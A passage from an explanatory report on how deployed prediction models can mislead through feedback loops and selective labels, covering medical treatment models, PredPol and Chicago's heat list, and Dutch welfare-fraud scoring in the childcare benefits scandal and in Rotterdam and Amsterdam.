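(700/900 + 800/1,100) / 2 ≈ 0.75.

The policy causes 200 deaths within six months, and the model's ranking improves because the model had already predicted that those people would die.

A better model would not prevent this. The researchers prove that if a treatment never makes the outcome less likely, and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUC can't fall, whatever its starting value. In their simulations of many combinations of risks and treatment effects, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

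### When a change in AUC means harm

A rising AUC can also be good news. It depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
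| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In every row, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. A rise in AUC means the gap between the groups has widened, so either the better-off group improved or the worse-off group declined. You can tell which happened from whose treatment changed. The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row, where patients with a poor prognosis lose treatment, so a wider gap means they did worse.

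The bottom row covers the common practice of using a risk model to choose high-risk people for treatment. Suppose that without treatment, 30% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk to 15%. The overall rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, while the model's AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon a policy that was preventing heart attacks. A low AUC after deployment, such as the one researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model, could in principle be partly due to successful treatment.

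### What calibration reveals

Calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and only 20% did. van Amsterdam and colleagues derive a general rule from this. If μ₀(x) and μ_f(x) are the rates of the outcome in group x before and after the model arrives, then

μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = [π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)].

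The first bracket is the change in treatment, and the second is the effect of treatment on that group, where Y₁ is the outcome with treatment and Y₀ is the outcome without it. For fast-growing tumors, the product is (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2, the drop of 20 percentage points.

A model that was well calibrated on the old data predicts μ₀(x). It stays well calibrated after deployment only if μ_f(x) equals μ₀(x), so for each group one of the brackets must be zero. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment does not affect its outcome. The researchers conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

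That conclusion is too strong when a treatment can itself cause harm, because the theorem shows only that using the model has not changed the outcome it predicts. If the center had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumors, 70% of them would still have survived and the model would have stayed calibrated, but the patients would have avoided the side effects. Similarly, ending life support for people who can't regain independence leaves their rate of independent recovery at zero, but it may spare them suffering or a life they would not have wanted.

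Poor calibration is hard to interpret in practice because new drugs or a different mix of patients can also make survival differ from a model's predictions. Staff who blame such changes may simply refit the model. It would then correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors, and doctors would keep withholding the treatment.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) concludes that decisions based on a well-calibrated model are not harmful on average. It compares decisions by their net benefit, a score that goes up for each treated patient who has the outcome and down for each treated patient who doesn't. At a threshold of 50%, the two count equally. In the original radiotherapy data, where the outcome is survival, treating everyone means treating 1,100 survivors and 900 non-survivors, for a net benefit of (1,100 − 900) / 2,000 = 0.10. Treating only slow-growing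 tumors means treating 700 survivors and 300 non-survivors, for a net benefit of (700 − 300) / 2,000 = 0.20. The second policy is the harmful one, but it scores twice as high because net benefit is based on the assumption that the people who will have the outcome are the ones worth treating.

Even a decision-maker who reasons perfectly can make a bad decision based on a calibrated prediction. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a mathematical example that can be illustrated with drug doses. A patient would score 1 on a measure of health at the standard dose, and a model correctly predicts a score of 2 under the care that past patients received. Those patients got one unit more than the standard dose, so the extra unit adds a point. A doctor who wrongly believes they got one unit less will conclude that the drug does harm and withhold an extra unit that would have helped. More accurate predictions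 would not correct this mistake, because the doctor needs to know how past patients were treated.

### What the theory leaves out

The results about AUC and calibration assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now follow the threshold exactly, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real models usually combine many features, and doctors often overrule them.

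The second assumption doesn't hold for life support after a cardiac arrest, because doctors were already withdrawing it from some patients before they had a model. A hospital therefore can't use the table to tell whether a rise in AUC means that patients are losing a chance to recover. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether a model did harm after a hospital deployed the model without proper testing.

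The calibration theorem can also fail when a model uses more features. Suppose two equally large groups of treated patients both have a 50% chance of survival, and the model's threshold leads doctors to stop treating both. If the treatment was helping the first group and harming the second, stopping it might lower survival to 40% in the first and raise it to 60% in the second. Half of the patients with a predicted 50% chance would still survive, so the model would look perfectly calibrated even though stopping treatment had caused deaths in the first group and prevented them in the second.

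### Testing patients' outcomes instead

van Amsterdam and colleagues examined guidance on medical AI from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. Both recommend monitoring models after deployment, but the monitoring they describe centers on predictive performance. A hospital could follow this advice and miss the harm in the radiotherapy example, particularly if it checked only the AUC.

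The researchers recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers have access to the model and the rest do not. The trial compares the outcomes of all patients in each group, whatever the model predicted for them. Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

In such a trial for cardiac arrest, doctors would still decide with each family whether to withdraw life support, so no one would withdraw it at random. Some of the doctors would also see the model's prediction. Researchers would count how many patients in each group were alive and independent after six months or a year. They would also need to record when and why doctors withdrew treatment, since using a model could leave the number of recoveries unchanged but change how many people survive with severe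 disability.

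## Crime forecasts that direct police patrols

A crime forecast can seem to come true by changing which crimes the police record. Officers sent to a street corner may see a drug sale that nobody would have reported, and the new record raises the forecast for that corner. How much this matters depends on which crimes go into the forecast and on whether patrols also prevent crime.

### How PredPol forecast places

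The best-known software for forecasting where crimes will happen came from PredPol, a company founded in 2012. According to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), almost sixty US cities used it by 2015. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and the police technology firm SoundThinking effectively bought it in 2023 (Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, *Predictive Policing*).

PredPol borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how it works. The software divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 meters and estimates the rate of crime in square n at time t as

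λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers past crimes in that square and tᵢ is the time of each one. The background rate μₙ is high in squares with a lot of crime over the past year. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately raises the rate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 0.03. The rate falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to normal after a month. In Los Angeles, the software repeated the calculation every morning, and officers received a map of the 20 squares with the highest rates.

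The software used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, not race or any other personal information. But the records depend on who noticed a crime. Residents report most burglaries and stolen cars, whether or not an officer is nearby. Police usually record drug possession only when an officer finds it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) calls the first kind reported incidents and the second kind discovered incidents. A forecast based on discovered incidents can reinforce itself, because it affects where officers look.

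### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wanted to compare police records with crime that the police had not recorded. They chose drug crime because health surveys ask people about drug use. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland using the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health and an artificial population that matched the city's residents.

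Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in neighborhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not White. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent police to areas that were already overrepresented in the records. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar.

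In the first simulation, the patrols did not affect the crime records. In a second, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted areas widened over the year.

PredPol did not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic that this was because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). In giving this good reason to leave drug crime out, the representative also conceded much of Lum and Isaac's point about what happens when a department includes it.

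Lum answered other critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. One objection was that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live doesn't accurately show where drug crime happens. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. The simulated feedback doesn't depend on the map, because if patrols find extra crime, they will distort even records that started out representative.

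Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure, though, so their simulation shows what would happen if patrols added to the records, but it doesn't measure how much they add.

### An urn model of the feedback loop

Ensign and colleagues worked out the consequences mathematically. Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the number of each color represents the crimes recorded so far in that district. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color is added. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A on a visit to A and λ_B on a visit to B. These are the true crime rates, so the model assumes that officers have no bias in what they notice.

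Suppose first that the two rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each color. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the chance that the next one is also in A is 2/3. The chance that the first two are both in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. Every possible split between the districts remains equally likely however many crimes are recorded. A's share of patrols eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

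With other starting numbers, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Larger starting numbers make the result less random but no more accurate. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. With those starting numbers, the first area would end up with about 62% of patrols even if drug crime were equally common in both, and its share would rarely fall outside 59% to 65%, because the old records would almost completely determine the split and new records would never correct it.

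Now let the crime rates differ. If x is A's share of the balls, then A's expected share of newly added balls is

xλ_A / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B].

This is larger than x whenever λ_A is larger than λ_B. The district with more crime therefore gets a larger share of the new balls than it has of the old ones, so its share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, a department that matched patrols to crime would send the officer to B on about 52% of days, but under the urn model the officer eventually goes there almost every day.

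"Eventually" can be an extremely long time. On the urn's average path, if both districts start with n₀ balls, their numbers satisfy

n_B / n₀ = (n_A / n₀)^(λ_B / λ_A).

With 100 balls of each color at the start, B's share would not reach 90% until more than three trillion crimes had been recorded in total, far more than any police force will see. The loop is faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

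PredPol used data from a limited period, so older records stopped affecting its forecasts. To imitate this, Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas and removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day. Estimated drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to nearly 100%. The researchers report similar results without removing balls, although the average path above implies a much slower rise.

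They also ran PredPol's own algorithm on the same two areas, where it learned from the previous 180 days. Over a simulated year, the split between the areas varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value.

### Discarding some of the discovered crimes

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the records from places that officers visit more often. When an officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and keeps the record only if the ball is the other district's color.

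Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, but officers spend 900 of 1,000 days in A. They find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw keeps 10% of the crimes from A, or nine, and 90% of those from B, also nine. The records now correctly show equal crime. In general, the expected additions are

A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)
B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

and because x(1 − x) appears in both, their ratio is λ_A to λ_B. A department could instead keep every record and give it less weight where patrols are frequent, which survey statisticians do when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

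In the simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right split, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy. A department can apply it without changing the software, because it only filters the input data. The correction can't help with a district that officers never visit, because they discover no crimes there to keep in the data. It also depends on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

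### What residents' reports change

Most crime forecasts also use residents' reports, which don't depend on where patrols are. Let w be the weight on discovered crimes and 1 − w the weight on reported ones, and suppose that both follow the true crime rates. If y is the share of patrols that B receives, the split is stable when

y / (1 − y) = (λ_B / λ_A) · [1 − w(1 − y)] / (1 − wy).

For crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, solving this equation gives the following results.

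| Weight on discovered crimes | Long-run share of patrols in B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% (the correct share) |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 99% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even a modest weight on residents' reports prevents the extreme outcome, because reports keep coming in from either district when nobody patrols there. But the split is exact only when discovered crimes get no weight or the districts have the same crime rate. The error grows as the difference in crime rates grows. For the two busiest Oakland areas, weighting reported and discovered crimes equally would give the first 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues fix this by filtering the discovered crimes as before and giving full weight to reports from the district that officers did not visit.

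Forecasting crime from victims' reports assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this assumption in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They simulated crimes in Bogotá, Colombia, to match each district's victimization rate, then deleted some according to how often victims in that district reported crimes. Forecasts based on the remaining crimes placed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, and too many where they usually did.

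If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 80 in one and 40 in the other, a model that treats reports as crimes will rate the first twice as dangerous. This error occurs even if no patrols are sent out. The harm also differs from the harm in Oakland, because people in the second district need the police and don't get them.

Dividing each district's count by its reporting rate would correct the totals, but the individual squares could still be wrong because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, reporting also varies within districts. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's records with those of similar areas to find odd reporting patterns. An odd pattern is a reason to investigate, but as the paper acknowledges, it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

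### The Los Angeles field trials

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's algorithm with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose 20 squares to mark on a map, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked the same, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were asked to spend spare time in the marked squares and police them as they saw fit. The trial covered 510 days and concerned burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which are mostly reported by victims.

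The algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analyst. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell in the algorithm's squares on days when officers did not have its map, compared with 2.1% in the analyst's squares on days when officers did not have the analyst's map. In two districts of Kent, England, where nobody patrolled according to either forecast, the figures were 9.8% for the algorithm and 6.8% for the analyst in one district, and 6.8% and 4.0% in the other.

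The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. The main result, a 7.4% reduction, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, is relative to an estimate of how much crime there would have been if officers had spent no time in the squares. The researchers based this estimate on the relationship between the number of crimes each day and the number of minutes of patrol. Each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43) on days with the algorithm's map and 0.47 fewer (standard error 0.51) on days with the analyst's map.

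The second estimate's lack of statistical significance does not show that the algorithm beat the analysts. At average patrol levels, the two estimates differ by about two crimes a week per division. If they are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly eight fewer crimes with the algorithm to three or four more. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the trial was not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

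Confounding is also a problem. Officers received their maps at random, but the time they spent in the squares was not random. They went there when they were free, and they probably had more free time on quiet days. More patrol time would then coincide with less crime even if the patrols had no effect.

Directly comparing days when officers (the police) used the algorithm's map with days when they used the analyst's avoids this. The Foothill division had 346 targeted crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. These counts are too small to reveal a difference of a few percent, which is about what the researchers' own estimates imply.

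Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of the other researchers sat on its advisory board. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes this conflict of interest and cites a randomized evaluation by the research organization RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime from a different forecasting program. RAND's researchers thought this result might be explained by low statistical power or by police units not carrying out the program properly.

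### Arrests by ethnicity

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to check whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. The table shows arrests inside the marked squares. North Hollywood had more analyst days than algorithm days, so its algorithm figures are scaled up to match.

| Division | Map | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 2 | 23 | 8 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 9 | 37 | 15 |
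| North Hollywood | Analyst | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15 | 31 | 11 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 71 | 25 | 6 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 158 | 44 | 6 |

Arrests in the squares roughly doubled with the algorithm, but the ethnic mix did not change significantly (P = 0.40). Recorded crime was also higher in the algorithm's squares, and arrests per crime were about the same as or lower than in the analysts' squares. In the divisions as a whole, neither the number of arrests nor their ethnic mix changed significantly.

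With so few arrests, the study could have missed a sizable shift in their racial makeup. Across the three divisions combined, Black people made up 49% of those arrested in the analysts' squares and 56% in the algorithm's. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −2 to 17 percentage points. Only about 3% of arrests on analyst days took place inside the squares, so even a large change there would barely affect the figures for whole divisions.

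The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who worked from the same department's records. If those records were biased, both maps could have reproduced the bias, and the comparison would have found no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

The trial also wasn't designed to detect a feedback loop. The maps alternated at random from day to day, so any extra crimes that officers discovered on the algorithm's days entered records that both sides used. Patrols also had much less to discover than with the drug crimes in Oakland's records, because the forecasts relied on burglaries and thefts. The researchers suggest that pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts arrests, or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

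### Simulated patrols and real ones

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive software with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which departments send officers to places with high recorded crime, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Both developed biases through feedback, so a department that replaces its software with older methods still has the problem. The predictive software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster and might have overtaken that of hot-spot policing in a longer simulation. In some versions, the software sent too many officers to White neighborhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

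Jabri studied real PredPol forecasts in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. On November 20, 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its daytime forecasts, which changed the squares that officers were told to patrol. PredPol's software kept producing the old forecasts as well. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers received before the change with squares that the same method chose afterward but officers never saw, while adjusting for recent crime.

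Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares in each shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Crime did not seem to move to neighboring squares. Traffic incidents, which officers mostly find for themselves, appeared to increase, but the increase was only marginally significant.

The two results have opposite effects on the forecast. If patrols prevent burglaries, a square that receives officers will have fewer recorded burglaries, and the software will eventually send officers elsewhere. If patrols mostly discover offenses, the square's recorded crime will rise and the officers will stay. The urn model includes only discovery, so it may greatly overstate the danger for a forecast based on burglary and greatly understate how much the choice of crimes matters.

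Jabri also found a racial difference that the Los Angeles study might have been too small to detect. In and around the marked squares, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not (P = 0.019 for the difference, relative to the arrests expected without patrols). Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted towards Black people. The jurisdiction did not track its patrol cars, but a rise in calls about gunfire from the marked squares suggests that officers went where the maps sent them.

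| Study | Taken from real life | Simulated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Drug-crime records in Oakland | Location of drug use, patrols, extra crimes found |
| Ensign and colleagues | Starting numbers of records in Oakland | Patrols and the crimes they found |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Rates of victimization and reporting in Bogotá | Individual crimes |
| Semsar and colleagues | Crime records in Baltimore | Patrols and the crimes they found |
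| Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues | Forecasts, patrols, crimes and arrests | Crime without any patrol |
| Jabri | Forecasts, crimes and arrests | That officers followed the maps |

None of these studies observed a runaway loop in a working system. Jabri comes closest, with evidence that patrols change records of the kind that forecasts use. Observing the loop would require following forecasts and patrols for years in a department that forecasts the crimes its officers discover, ideally with some areas patrolled at random for comparison.

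### Chicago's list of people at risk

Some forecasts are about people instead of places. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was on the department's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subjects List.

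Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the list's pilot version for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. The pilot began in March 2013 with 426 people. The model estimated a person's risk of being killed from only two counts, both drawn from the previous five years. The first was how many times the person had been arrested together with someone who later became a homicide victim. The second counted indirect links to such victims, through a shared associate.

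The model was therefore trained to predict who would be a victim of homicide, but the police treated the people on the list as "persons of interest". Commanders in the city's 22 districts received the names without specific instructions on how to help the people listed. Seven districts assigned officers to contact them, ten told officers to make contact if they came across them, and five combined the two approaches. Only one district had a formal program, in which a commander and a nonprofit representative visited people to tell them of their risk. The list did not come up in more than two thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers watched at the department's management meetings.

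The police would not choose names at random, so the researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They could do this because officials listed people with lower scores in some districts that had few high-risk residents, and left out some high scorers elsewhere. The researchers weighted a comparison group of 17,754 people with links to homicide victims to resemble the listed group in age, arrests and other respects. The weighted group still had a lower average risk score, 209 compared with 269, and the researchers adjusted for this in the analysis.

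Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. An unrecorded difference between the groups could also explain the higher arrest rate.

The whole city had 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list appeared (95% interval 0.2 to 7.6). But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in earlier months, they found similar drops, so homicides had already been falling faster than the long-term trend.

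A list of 426 people could hardly have changed Chicago's homicide total. Saunders and colleagues mention 1% a year as an example of a very high risk of homicide. At that rate, about four people on the list would be killed in a year, while the city had 405 homicides in the year after the list began. Saving all four would have lowered the total by about 1%, far too little to detect. The finding of no benefit is still believable, mainly because most people on the list received little that could have helped them.

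Such a list can also raise the scores of the people on it. If being listed brings more contact with the police, it can lead to more arrests, including arrests alongside friends. Each joint arrest could create another link and raise the scores of everyone involved, even if their actual risk had not changed.

### Laws and newer systems

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime if the system relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", the Act also allows systems that combine a profile with other evidence, though it classes them as high-risk. The ban covers forecasts about people, so it generally doesn't apply to forecasts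 about places, such as PredPol's. Chicago's first model might have been a difficult case because it predicted who would be killed, and the ban covers predictions of who will commit a crime.

In August 2025 the UK government announced an interactive map of England and Wales that is meant to show where crime is likely to happen, with £4 million in initial funding. The government plans to combine data from police, councils and social services, and to have the map fully operational by 2030. The results will depend partly on how many of the records come from victims and how many from officers who were already watching an area.

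In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the U.S. Border Patrol was using license-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious, including drivers far from the border. Local police sometimes then stopped them for minor reasons, such as speeding or tinted windows. Officers learn only what is in the cars they stop, which is again the problem of selective labels. A list of successful searches can't show whether the algorithm works, since officers who stop enough cars will find something in a few of them. The agency would also need to know how often officers find the same things when they search comparable drivers the algorithm didn't flag.

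## Welfare fraud scores and automated debts

Welfare agencies, like police officers who learn only what is in the cars they stop, find fraud only in the cases they investigate. They pay far more people than they can check, and many use software to choose whom to investigate. The results of those investigations become the data for the next choice. The harm from a wrong choice depends on what officials are allowed to demand from the person afterwards.

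### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later, so a parent who makes a mistake can owe a lot of money by the time anyone notices. In 2013 the authority introduced a risk model meant to catch mistakes earlier. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked.

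The developers trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare center. Every month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. They could withhold payment and ask the parent for documents, but could not see why an application had scored highly.

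One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough to produce a high score alone. The authority removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed it no longer helped to predict errors. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, including dual nationals, although press accounts such as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) list dual nationality as a risk factor in the scandal. The authority did keep records of people's second nationalities, and its staff searched for applicants of particular nationalities when they suspected organized fraud.

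The regulator found the record-keeping, the indicator and the searches unlawful, and it found the indicator and the searches discriminatory too. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully. The model had no indicator for that, and nationality was a poor substitute. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, a statement its director corrected in 2019.

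NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face some kind of check. That figure covers the authority's whole approach to fraud, so the model's share of the disparity is unknown.

### What the recovery rules added

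The model selected which applications to check, but it did not determine whether anyone owed money or influence how much officials demanded. For years, the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs lost their right to the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,000 and the parent should pay €2,000, but can find receipts for only €1,800. Under a proportional rule, the parent has documented €11,800 of the €12,000 and would repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay the full €10,000, sixty times as much.

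A family's expected loss is roughly

chance of a check × chance that officials find a fault × amount they reclaim.

If the model doubled the first term for foreign parents, it doubled their expected loss. The recovery rule could multiply the last term by sixty for everyone. An unbiased model would have spread these demands more evenly, but they would still have ruined families. Many parents also came under suspicion for other reasons, such as investigators' distrust of their childcare provider. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports notes that it remains unclear how large a role the model played.

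Parents who went to court usually lost. The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the rule until October 2019. The head of the data protection regulator has accused the court of discrimination (DutchNews, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021).

The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. According to Amnesty International, it needed to show that the system was efficient, which gave it an incentive to recover as much money as it could, and it left parents for years without an answer about what they had done wrong. A first parliamentary inquiry found violations of basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. A second concluded in February 2024 that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", and that the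 same could happen again. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the use of nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021) and a further €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, 2022).

In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Rotterdam's model and selective labels

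Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, and in 2017 it began scoring them for fraud risk using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model from the city, along with real training records that officials had accidentally left in a web page's code. The model used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there.

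The label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. The city therefore had labels only for people it had already investigated. It had picked some of them at random and others through anonymous tips, the previous model's scores or themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those in the random sample.

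These are selective labels, like those in the pneumonia records, which covered only hospital patients. They mislead when, for example, two groups of welfare recipients make mistakes equally often but the city checks one group three times as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recipients with an error in their claim | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Recipients checked | 3,000 | 1,000 |
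| Errors found | 600 | 200 |
| Errors found, as a share of the whole group | 6% | 2% |
| Errors found, as a share of those checked | 20% | 20% |

A developer who treats everyone without a recorded error as error-free will conclude that group A is three times as risky. Using only people the city has checked, as Rotterdam did, gives the right answer in this example. Group A still suffers more, because 2,400 of its members go through checks that find no error, compared with 800 in group B.

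The model gets the right answer here because the city picked people at random within each group. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the checks in group A followed tips, and half of the tips were correct. The city finds 1,000 errors from tips and 200 from its other 1,000 checks, so 40% of the people it checked in group A had an error, compared with 20% in group B. The model will rate group A as twice as risky, though the groups are identical. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year with the newest investigations, including those the model had prompted, so this kind of mistake could persist.

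Recipients under 27 made up nearly 7% of the welfare population but only 0.4% of the training records, or 52 people. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised a recipient's fraud score.

The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 1,000 investigations would find errors by 315 people instead of 210, the other 685 people would be investigated without having made any errors. The 315 errors would be about 5% of all those among the city's recipients. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's accuracy curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing".

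Lighthouse also changed one characteristic at a time to see how the scores changed. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be there as a single Dutch man. Lighthouse did not have the labels, so it could not test whether the groups with higher scores made more errors, or how much of the suspicion was mistaken.

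The Pulitzer Center reports that Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says the algorithm did not process age, which contradicts the documents Lighthouse obtained. According to the entry, Rotterdam gave up on an improved version because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would reveal people's origins.

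### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of its investigations, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same readable type of model that revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. It used only 15 inputs, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the Participatieraad, a council representing welfare recipients, pointed out inputs that could still lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot.

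The labels again came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they involved subjective judgment. Staff had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% in their normal work.

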